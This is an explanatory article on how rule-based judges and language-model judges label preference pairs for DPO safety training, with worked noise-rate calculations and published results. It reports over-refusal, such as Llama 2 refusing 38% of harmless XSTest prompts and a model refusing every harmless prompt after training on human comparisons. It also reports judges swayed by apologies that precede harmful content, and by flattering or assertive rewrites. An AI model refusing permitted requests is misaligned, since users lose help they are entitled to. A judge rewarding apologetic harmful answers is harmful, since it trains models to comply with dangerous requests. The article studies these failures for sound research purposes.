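# Choosing a judge for preference labels in safety training: rule-based judges and API-hosted language models

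## How an automatic judge produces training data for DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and training shifts the model towards the chosen responses. Developers use DPO in safety training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A dataset may need thousands of pairs, so an automatic judge often marks the responses instead of a person. A judge is any procedure that decides which response in a pair to mark as chosen, such as a set of fixed rules or a second language model that reads both responses and names the better one.

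Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) point out in *PLC-DPO* that DPO treats every recorded preference as fully reliable, although real labels are affected by disagreement between annotators, the biases of model judges, and surface cues such as length or confident wording. A model trained with DPO can therefore learn the judge's biases.

### Where AI preference labels come from

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model (a second network that scores responses) on those comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Two papers changed different parts of this method.

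*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced crowdworkers with a language model as the source of harmlessness labels. In earlier work at Anthropic, crowdworkers had chosen the more harmless of two responses, and they rewarded evasion. The assistant trained on their choices often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable query it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In the new method, the language model received the conversation, one of 16 written principles drawn at random, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). The team recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with no human harmlessness labels, while the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons still came from people. The team then trained a reward model on both sets, as in ordinary RLHF.

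In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the reward model and trained the language model directly on the comparisons. Most of their labels came from people, but one experiment already used a sentiment classifier as an automatic judge to pick the more positive of two continuations of a film review.

A standard DPO pair records only which response won, so anyone who wants the judge's confidence later has to store it separately. Bai and colleagues kept the judge's probabilities as training targets and found that they worked much better than zeros and ones when the judge answered without first writing out its reasoning.

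### Two prompts through the pipeline

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, and 200 harmful counterparts made with minimal edits. One pair contrasts "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, with "kill a person". This section uses both as examples, phrased as how-to questions.

Each prompt first needs two responses. In Rafailov and colleagues' outline, both come from the reference model, which is the model before DPO begins. Two responses sampled from one model can easily be alike, and the model being trained learns little from a pair of near-identical refusals. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, used a separate model with three instructions, which encouraged direct, cautious or strongly restrictive responses. Their 3,020 prompts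 yielded 9,060 candidates. Suppose each of our two prompts now has one response that answers and one that refuses.

The judge compares the two responses. A correct verdict marks the refusal as chosen for the question about killing a person, and the answer as chosen for the Python question. The stored record holds the prompt, the chosen text and the rejected text. One prompt in Lyu and Rahmani's data asks for examples of boring and entertaining attorney advertising. One response discusses the contrast, the other declines to analyse advertising for legal services, and the label marks the first as chosen.

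A judge may also abstain, giving a pair no label. Lyu and Rahmani dropped a pair when no rule covered one of the responses or when both responses earned the same rank, leaving 465 of 481 pairs. They then trained on those pairs for three passes. The judge plays no part in training, so a wrong label is reused unchanged on every pass.

### From the label to the loss

DPO rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into the probability of winning a comparison. Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality score r(x, y). The probability that y₁ beats y₂ is then

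P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so equal scores give one half and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

RLHF would fit a separate network to r. Rafailov and colleagues started instead from the goal that RLHF pursues, a high reward with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, and used a known result about the best possible model π under that goal:

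r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In this equation π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole response y after the prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, which stays frozen. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is a normalising term that would be expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The difference that remains is the margin. With π now standing for the model in training, and the prompt left out to save space:

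s = β [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

The margin measures how far the trained model favours the chosen response more than the reference model does. By the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(s) is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label, and the loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(s)

which training averages over the dataset and tries to make small.

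At the start of training the two models are identical, so s = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Lyu and Rahmani used β = 0.1. With that value, if training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 15, the margin becomes 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to σ(−s), where s is the margin. This factor is 0.5 at the start, about 0.12 when the margin reaches 2, and close to 1 when the model strongly favours the rejected response. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the model disagrees with the label, which helps only if the label is correct.

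Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, write the same loss with the judge's label as a separate factor. They put the two responses in an order that does not depend on the label, compute the margin d for that order, and multiply it by Y, which is +1 if the label favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second. The loss is −log σ(Y·d), so once the pairs exist, the judge contributes only the sign Y for each pair.

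### Why safety labels run in two directions

"I can't help with that" should win after our harmful prompt and lose after our harmless one. A judge that always preferred refusals would get only the first right. Röttger and colleagues observe that a model that refused everything would be perfectly harmless and completely useless. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Llama 2, a 2023 chat model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the harmless XSTest prompts with its original system prompt. Röttger and colleagues suggest that such models are overly sensitive to certain words and phrases.

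The judge has to read the request correctly before it can rank the responses. Under Lyu and Rahmani's rules, a language model first records attributes of the prompt, including its topic and whether it asks for a specific method. The Python question asks for a method on a benign topic, so an answer counts as helpful compliance and a refusal as unjustified. If the model recorded the topic as violence but got everything else right, the same answer would count as harmful compliance and the same refusal as justified, so this one error would reverse the label.

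A reversed label on the Python question could also encourage the model to refuse other harmless questions that contain alarming words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to a similarity that base models learn in pretraining between toxic prompts and prompts that only seem toxic. The greater the similarity, the more readily what a model learns from one kind transfers to the other. The opposite labeling mistake, marking an answer to a harmful request as chosen, teaches the model to comply with such requests.

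Transfer also makes correctly labelled harmless prompts valuable if they share cues with harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes an experiment with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and sees no comparisons. Training on 248 benign examples that reused "refusal triggers", cues extracted from the harmful training data, gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than training on about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset. If the same holds for DPO, the pairs that do most to prevent over-refusal are also the ones an unreliable judge is most likely to mislabel.

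DPO can make a model refuse fewer benign prompts while it keeps refusing harmful ones. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of safety training in Hausa, a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning refused 40.5% of benign prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. The paper's explanation is that DPO widens the gap between a preferred refusal and a dispreferred compliance. This explains the results on harmful prompts better than those on benign prompts, where refusals had to become rarer.

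Some safety datasets, by design, contain few preference pairs that discourage over-refusal. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate preference labels for helpfulness and safety. They used only the safety labels to decide which response was chosen, and they note that their method does not specifically target over-refusal.

### Kinds of judge

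A rule-based judge reaches its verdict by fixed written rules, which it applies to the text or to attributes extracted from the text. A language model judge is a language model with a prompt that asks it to compare or score responses. It may run on the developer's own machines, or it may be an API-hosted judge, which runs on a provider's servers and charges by use. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which a customer's program sends text to the provider's model.)

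It is easy to treat the decision as one between free local rules and a paid remote model. That runs two separate choices together, and all four combinations are possible:

| | On the developer's machines | Through a provider's API |
|---|---|---|
| Rules give the verdict | Eight rules over attributes that a local Llama-3.3-70B assigns (Lyu and Rahmani) | The same rules over attributes from an API-hosted model |
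| A language model gives the verdict | The same Llama-3.3-70B, prompted directly as a judge (Lyu and Rahmani) | GPT-4.1 mini comparing responses, which Liu and colleagues used for evaluation |

The same model appears in both cells of the left-hand column. In the upper cell, it fills in fields such as the topic of the prompt and whether the response is a refusal, and rules choose the winner from those fields. Anyone can recompute the verdict from the fields without calling the model again, but if the model gets a field wrong, the verdict will still be wrong. A rule-based judge that matches words in the text needs no model, but it has to infer the meaning of "kill" from the words around it.

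The judge in *Constitutional AI* worked from written principles, but it was a language model judge rather than a rule-based one because the model decided what each principle implied for the two responses.

### Noise rate and three kinds of error

The noise rate, ε, is the share of pairs whose label is the reverse of the correct one. At ε = 0.1, 100 of every 1,000 pairs train the model towards the opposite of what the developer wants. The rate doesn't identify which pairs are mislabelled. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work on robust training for assuming that every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled, and they give each pair its own flip probability, ε_x. If p is the true probability of preferring the response that the label favours, the probability of observing that label is (1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p). ε_x depends on different things for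 different kinds of error.

Random error is equally likely on every pair, so ε_x is constant. For example, a labelling script makes random errors if it swaps chosen and rejected on one pair in twenty, regardless of the prompt's topic.

Difficulty-dependent errors are more likely when the two responses are close in quality. For example, a judge might compare two refusals of a request for bomb instructions and pick the one with the slightly worse explanation. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates these errors by flipping the labels of close comparisons often and clear ones hardly ever, and treats this as more realistic than uniform noise.

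Systematic error recurs whenever a recognisable feature is present. The standard safety example is a judge that prefers a response because it opens with an apology, even though dangerous instructions follow. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested eleven judge models, the newest from mid-2024, on pairs made of a response and a copy with an apology added. The right verdict was always a tie, yet the apology skewed preferences by up to 98%. That test is extreme because the two texts had no other differences. When the judges compared responses from two different models, an added apology moved the win rate by at most 15 points.

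Two judges with the same ε can do quite different harm. Random errors don't push the model in any consistent direction, but a hundred wrong labels that all reward apologies train it to apologise. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with flips that favoured shorter responses. When flips favoured shorter responses, a loss function designed to withstand noisy labels did worse than plain DPO at flip rates of 20% and above.

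Some pairs have no correct label to reverse. Cho and colleagues treat these as ties. Both responses may be equally good or equally bad, or the evidence may be too weak to favour either. The noise rate excludes ties. A judge that must always pick a winner will label them anyway, and DPO will train on those labels as if they were real preferences.

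## Rule-based judges

The simplest rule-based judge for safety pairs searches each response for stock refusal phrases. More elaborate ones use a language model to answer narrow questions about a response, then apply written rules to the answers to reach a verdict. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, published in 2024, are the main example, although OpenAI built them for reinforcement learning, not DPO.

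### A keyword list and a rule

A keyword judge needs a label for the prompt, harmful or harmless, which comes from the dataset or from a separate classifier. It searches both responses for phrases on a list. HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, supplies a list of 31, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". A response that contains any of them counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as compliance. The judge picks the refusal if the prompt is harmful and the compliance if it is harmless. If both responses count as refusals or both count as compliance, they tie, and the judge must either abstain or choose by some other means.

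For the question about killing a Python process, the judge picks "Run the kill command with the process number" over "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" because only the refusal contains a listed phrase. The check costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same text.

However, the list covers only wording. A judge using it would label "I'm sorry your script froze. Run the kill command" as a refusal, and "It might help to talk to someone you trust", in reply to the question about killing a person, as compliance.

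### How often keywords agree with people

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would design toxic proteins and needed a reliable way to detect refusals. They sampled 200 responses across 32 models, and two annotators labeled each as a refusal or compliance. The annotators agreed on 90.5% and settled the rest by discussion, giving 94 refusals and 106 compliant responses.

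The HarmBench list correctly classified 77.5% of the 200 responses. It found 53 of the 94 refusals (a recall of 56.4%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 106 compliant responses, so 93.0% of the responses it flagged were real refusals (its precision). Most of the 41 refusals it missed used indirect language. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, reached 94.0% accuracy with a plain prompt and no examples. A small classifier from the SORRY-Bench project, trained on human judgements of refusals, reached 90.0%.

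Phrase matching did better in Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Three of the authors labelled responses to all 450 XSTest prompts. On the 401 responses where they agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a trained classifier. Leaving out the 49 disputed responses raises both methods' agreement rates. On all 450, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time. Phrase matching agreed with individual annotators on 84% to 88% of responses, while the annotators agreed with each other on 90% to 95%.

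The two studies used different prompts, models and phrase lists, so the gap between 77.5% and 90.0% can't be clearly attributed to any one difference. The most likely cause is how the models worded their refusals. A phrase list detects only refusals that contain its phrases, and a newer model may use others. Anyone who plans to use a keyword judge should measure its recall on responses from their own model. A couple of hundred hand-labelled responses are enough to reveal a shortfall as large as the one Quan and colleagues found.

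Rules can also be more accurate than a model if the model is small and the task suits rules. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa, and used Gemma-3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to judge which responses were refusals. They then ran a rule-based screen on 500 responses that this judge had labelled refusals. The screen flagged 138 as probably mislabelled, and at least two of three human annotators confirmed 123 of those. It marked another 345 as clear refusals, and the annotators disputed none. In a typical mislabelled response, the model says it has no survey data but still gives an estimate of 3.

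That task favours rules because a real answer is a value on a known scale. The sample also contained only responses that the judge had already labelled as refusals, so it cannot be used to estimate how many refusals either method would miss.

### From single responses to pairs

DPO needs a verdict on a pair, and a detector's errors on single responses combine in a way that its accuracy figure doesn't reveal. Suppose a pair contains one real refusal and one compliant response, the prompt label is correct, and errors on the two responses are independent. From the counts in Quan and colleagues, the HarmBench list flags the refusal with probability 53/94 ≈ 0.564 and the compliant response with probability 4/106 ≈ 0.038. Then:

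- The label is correct if the list flags only the refusal: 0.564 × 0.962 ≈ 0.54.
- The label is reversed if the list flags only the compliant response: 0.436 × 0.038 ≈ 0.02.
- The pair is tied in every other case: about 0.44.

Nearly all of the ties arise because the list flags neither response. What the judge does with them matters more than anything else in the design. If it drops them, the noise rate among the remaining pairs is 0.016 / (0.543 + 0.016), or about 3%. If it breaks them at random, half of them come out wrong, and the noise rate is 0.016 + 0.441/2, or about 24%. The same calculation for the other two detectors gives:

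| Detector | Correct | Reversed | Tied | Noise rate, ties dropped | Noise rate, ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench keyword list | 54% | 2% | 44% | 3% | 24% |
| SORRY-Bench classifier | 81% | 1% | 18% | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 0.2% | 12% | 0.2% | 6% |

A keyword judge that abstains on ties is therefore much more accurate than its 77.5% suggests. The price is lost data. To end up with 1,000 labelled pairs of this kind, a developer would have to generate about 1,790. (A cheaper remedy may be to send only the ties to a paid judge, an option that belongs with the discussion of cost.)

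The lost pairs are also a biased sample, because every correctly labelled pair contains a refusal with a listed phrase. Training therefore favours stock refusals on harmful prompts and discourages them on harmless ones. The model gets almost no training against indirect over-refusal, such as politely changing the subject when someone asks about Python.

When both responses are refusals, the list finds one and misses the other in 2 × 0.564 × 0.436 ≈ 49% of pairs, and the judge picks a winner where it should have declared a tie. On a harmful prompt, it prefers the stock refusal, even if the indirect one is kinder and more useful. On a harmless prompt, it prefers the indirect refusal, which teaches the model to refuse in words that the list doesn't contain. The noise rate doesn't count these labels, but DPO still trains on them. The errors are systematic because the same phrases decide the outcome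 every time.

The independence assumption is a simplification, because two responses from one model often share an opening. If both begin with "As an AI", the judge flags both and the pair ties.

### What a refusal rule misses

The keyword judge counts "I'm sorry" as a refusal whatever follows it, so on a harmful prompt it can choose a response that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions. The HarmBench list flagged 4 compliant responses, about 4% of the compliant responses in that sample, which suggests that this was uncommon there. Zahraei and colleagues describe the same pattern in their survey data, where an explicit refusal sometimes came directly before the exact value requested. Replacing the keywords with a language model judge would not necessarily solve the problem, since apologies strongly swayed the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested.

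Partial answers are even harder to judge, because people disagree about them. One XSTest prompt discussed by Joad and colleagues asks how to "annihilate" bed bugs. The response declined to give specific pest control advice but then offered general information, and the annotators split on whether this was a refusal.

For some requests, a partial answer is best. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks. Both asked for the same information, but o3 fully answered the neutrally worded version and flatly refused the blunter one. OpenAI had trained it to either comply or refuse, depending on the prompt's apparent intent.

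A good response to either version might point to safety standards and leave out the operational figures. A rule with only two categories scores this response the same as a flat refusal if it contains a refusal phrase, and the same as the full set of instructions if it doesn't. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in safety training from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, so the problem is growing.

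Compliant responses also differ in how much harm they could do. Ten of the models that Quan and colleagues tested refused none of the toxin prompts, but the share of their responses that contained a plausible toxin, according to computational screening, ranged from 0% to 24.4%. A refusal rule gives a dangerous sequence and a meaningless one the same label. Language models that read the output as text also mostly fail to distinguish them. The best one in the study caught only 17.5% of the sequences that the screening tools had flagged.

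### How Rule-Based Rewards work

A natural way to address these gaps is to check each response for other features besides refusal. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method based on the observation that language models classify one specific feature more accurately than they rate a whole response against a long policy.

The method starts from a written policy that assigns each request one of three response types. A hard refusal, used when someone asks for malware, for example, is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used when someone talks about self-harm, declines with empathy and encourages the person to seek help. The third type is to comply with the request.

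The team then broke the policy into 21 yes-or-no statements about a response, called propositions, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content". A language model grader reads the prompt and the response and answers yes or no for each proposition. The method keeps the probability of a yes as well as the answer.

Written rules sort the combinations of answers into ranked classes. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, the ideal response apologises, states that it can't comply and doesn't judge the user. A refusal that lectures the user ranks lower. A response with disallowed content ranks at the bottom even if it begins with a polite apology, as long as the grader notices the content.

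To turn the ranking into a reward, the team added a weighted sum to the score from an ordinary reward model that had learned only helpfulness:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a feature of the response, either the probability of a proposition or the probability of a class, and each w is a weight. There are between 18 and 23 features, depending on the response type. To fit the weights, the team had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, for example one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the disallowed content. For every two responses where the rules rank a above b, the fitting minimises

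max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

This loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. A lead of 0.4 would give a loss of 0.6, and fitting would adjust the weights to widen the gap. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The human work was labelling 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's prompts.

Training then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes new responses throughout training, and the grader scores each one. With DPO, the judge does all its labelling before training begins.

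### What the experiment found

Mu and colleagues compared three large models, each about the size of GPT-4. One learned only from helpfulness data, the second also learned from safety comparisons by experienced human annotators, and the third used Rule-Based Rewards. Members of the research team graded the models' responses to 283 prompts that deserved an answer and 70 that deserved a hard refusal, without knowing which model had written each response. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it.

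| Safety training | No disallowed content | No over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The model trained with human comparisons was the safest, but it refused too much. The model trained with rules scored under 3 points lower on safety and 12 points better on over-refusal. Its F1 score was only 1.3 points higher than that of the model with no safety training, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

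A larger automated test on 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations separates those two models better. The share of safe responses was 69% without safety training, 96% with rules and nearly 100% with human comparisons. The test used the same propositions as the training reward, so its errors may favour the rules. With Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier from Meta, the three figures were 86%, 95% and 99%, so the order is the same but the gain from rules is much smaller.

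The results depend heavily on the grader. Its average accuracy on the hand-labelled set rose with model size, from 44% for the smallest model the team tried to 68%, 75% and then 94%. In a further experiment, larger graders produced models with less over-refusal and about the same safety, which suggests that a weak grader mostly reduces helpfulness.

Accuracy also varies widely between propositions, which an average doesn't show. The second-largest grader was right only 29% of the time on whether a response states an inability to comply, while a smaller grader was right 94% of the time. Even the largest was only 83% accurate on whether a response fully complies. Anyone who copies the design needs to test each proposition with the grader they plan to use.

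### Using graded rules to label DPO pairs

A judge could use the same propositions to label pairs for DPO. It would place each response in a class, mark the one in the higher class as chosen, and abstain when both fall in the same class. It would need no fitted weights. Lyu and Rahmani's judge works in a similar way, and a later section compares its labels with those of a language model judge on the same pairs.

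Mu and colleagues report error rates that resemble a noise rate for such a judge. With the largest grader, the combined reward scored a flawed response above the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals and 1.5% for requests that deserved an answer. The rates would almost certainly be higher on real pairs, because a model wrote these responses to display particular flaws and the team used the same rules to filter them.

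The prompt label is a weaker point. Mu and colleagues compared automatic labels for their training prompts with human ones. People agreed with 85% of the automatic labels that called for an answer and 90% of those that called for a hard refusal. If the people were right, about 15% of the prompts labeled as deserving an answer called for some kind of refusal, and a judge that relied on those labels would reward the wrong response. In the keyword example with ties dropped, a 15% error rate in the prompt labels would raise the noise rate from 3% to about 17%, and improving the refusal detector would barely reduce it. Datasets such as XSTest largely avoid this problem because their prompts were written to be either harmful or harmless.

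DPO also lacks a safeguard that reinforcement learning provides. When Mu and colleagues first trained on the human comparisons, the model refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the data came with a low-ranked refusal, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, yet it was enough to cause these refusals. The team fixed the data by adding a refusal as a losing response for each harmless prompt.

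Mu and colleagues argue that Rule-Based Rewards avoid this failure because the reward penalises over-refusals as the model produces them during training. DPO learns only from the pairs it receives, so even with accurate rules, those pairs must include enough refusals of harmless prompts for the judge to reject.

### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use it for later models. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5 to reward the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows, an approach Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions.

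Two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), and the reward is their product, h × s. A clear explanation of a refusal, or a safer alternative, counts towards helpfulness. With invented scores, for example, full instructions for something dangerous might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 would get 0.2, and a safe partial answer with h = 0.7 and s = 1 would get 0.7. The product ranks the three sensibly, which a refuse-or-comply rule can't do.

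Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with one that differed only in this part of its training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. The two models were about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious requests.

OpenAI continued in this direction with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is better than its predecessor at both completing unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals, and lists changes to grading during reinforcement learning among the alignment improvements. It doesn't say whether the 2024 propositions are still part of that grading.

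### Learning the rules from data

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, and a new policy or kind of response requires more rules. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) instead extracts rules from existing preference pairs. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, reads each labeled pair and explains why the chosen response is better. It then turns each chain of reasoning into explicit rules and merges duplicates, which shrinks the set of rules to 1% or 2% of its original size. For one dataset, 256 pairs were enough to extract the rules.

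During training, a smaller model checks each new response against every rule, and the share of rules the response satisfies becomes an extra reward. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, the trained model won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 after a correction for length, while the best baseline won 16.8%.

Hand-made choices still mattered a lot. Wang and Xiong scaled the rule reward and told the checking model to accept only concise responses. In two variants without some or all of these additions, the win rate fell to 16.5% and 14.5%, below the best baseline. The checks also varied when random sampling was switched on. When the team asked the checking model the same question 100 times, it gave its more common answer about 83% of the time on average. They switched sampling off for the main training runs.

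Wang and Xiong tested helpfulness, not safety. A related method, data-adaptive safety rules, keeps a large pool of safety rules and selects the few that matter most for each pair. In both cases, learned rules reproduce the faults of the labels they come from. If the original annotators favoured apologies, the extracted rules may well reward apologies. A person can at least read such a rule and delete it, which is much harder to do with a preference encoded in a reward model's weights. But the method needs trustworthy preference labels, and a developer who is still choosing a judge may not have any.

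## Language model judges

A language model judge needs only a prompt that describes what makes one response better, not a phrase list or existing preference labels. It can recognise an indirect refusal or give credit for a safe partial answer, which a keyword judge can't do. But it has no list of rules to inspect for mistakes, so researchers find them by comparing its verdicts with human ones, or by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the two responses, and counting how many verdicts change.

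### How a verdict becomes a label

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Each prompt contained an introduction to the task, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". They took the probabilities PaLM 2 assigned to "1" and "2" as the next word and rescaled them to add up to one. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. On harmlessness, the labels matched human preferences only about 70% of the time, but people rated 88% of the responses from the model trained on these labels as harmless, compared with 76% for a model trained on human labels.

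A language model can judge two responses pairwise, by comparing them directly, or pointwise, by seeing one at a time and giving each a score. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used a pointwise scale from 1 to 7 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, so a judge split evenly between 4 and 5 gives 4.5. The response with the higher score becomes the chosen one.

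The label can depend on the judging procedure. This table illustrates this with invented numbers for the harmless question about killing a Python process, which one response answers and the other refuses.

| Procedure | What the judge returns | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, answer shown first | 0.70 for the answer | Answer chosen |
| Pairwise, refusal shown first | 0.60 for the refusal | Refusal chosen |
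| Both orders, probabilities averaged | (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55 for the answer | Answer chosen |
| Both orders, verdicts must agree | One verdict each way | None |
| Pointwise, whole numbers | 5 and 5 | None |
| Pointwise, weighted by probability | 5.3 for the answer, 4.9 for the refusal | Answer chosen |

This judge tends to favor whichever response comes first. If a developer queried it only once per pair, the label would depend on whether the script put the refusal first or second.

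With two responses to a prompt, pointwise judging and pairwise judging in both orders each take two calls. With four responses, pointwise judging takes four calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve.

### Comparing or scoring

Side-by-side comparison draws the judge's attention to differences, including ones that don't matter. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. Across four open models from 2024, preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the responses directly (pairwise) and about 9% when it scored each one separately (pointwise). Some of the rewrites may have been real improvements, since another language model produced them, but both formats used the same rewrites.

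Pointwise and pairwise judges also differ in how often they produce ties. When two responses followed every instruction equally well and differed only in style, the pointwise judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time. The pairwise judges could declare a tie but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases. This favours pointwise scoring for DPO when many pairs contain two similar refusals, because a forced choice between them would train the model on style. However, a coarse scale can also hide a small but real difference, such as one refusal pointing to better help than the other.

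### Policies, examples and reasoning

A longer prompt doesn't always produce a better judge. In Lee and colleagues' harmlessness test, the judge agreed with people 69.4% of the time when given a short instruction and 70.1% when given a detailed one. Adding two worked examples to the short instruction raised agreement to 72.1%. Asking for reasoning before the verdict, without examples, raised agreement from 69.4% to 70.6% with the short instruction and left it at 70.1% with the detailed one.

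Newer models gain more from reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as correct and tested smaller judges against them. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, picked the right response in 79.8% of pairs when it answered without reasoning and in 85.0% when it reasoned first. After training on the larger model's verdicts, these figures rose to 90.0% and 94.8%.

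They also tried giving a judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for the specific request. This raised the untrained Qwen3-14B's agreement score from 42 to 61, where 100 is perfect agreement, when it scored single responses. The prompt already included general advice about quality, so the gain came from spelling out what a good response to that request would contain. A safety judge could get similar help from a policy that specifies which requests should get an answer, a refusal or something in between.

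In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study of safety judges, a vague question left much to the judges' interpretation. The prompt asked which of two outputs was safer, or whether they tied, and gave two worked examples but no written policy. The human annotators had training and a detailed rubric. On 2,303 pairs, the eleven judges agreed with the human majority 62% to 71% of the time overall, and none reached 60% on self-harm. GPT-4o scored 68% overall, far below its 94% at detecting refusals. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking instead whether a response contains a particular kind of harm, which is close to the design of OpenAI's propositions.

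### What an agreement figure means

Some of the agreement between a judge and a person is luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If every pair has a winner and each position wins equally often, p_e is one half and κ = 2p_o − 1. With a noise rate of ε, p_o = 1 − ε and κ = 1 − 2ε, so a judge that mislabels 10% of pairs has a kappa of 0.8.

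In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) applied this correction to 21 judge models from nine providers, the newest released in March 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments on three public test sets. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human verdicts, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.51, with raw agreement of 85%.

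Chance agreement explains only part of that gap. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (either response or a tie), and Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third. Correcting for that would reduce 0.85 only to (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67 ≈ 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If so, the judges are reasonably good at picking the response people prefer but much worse at recognizing ties.

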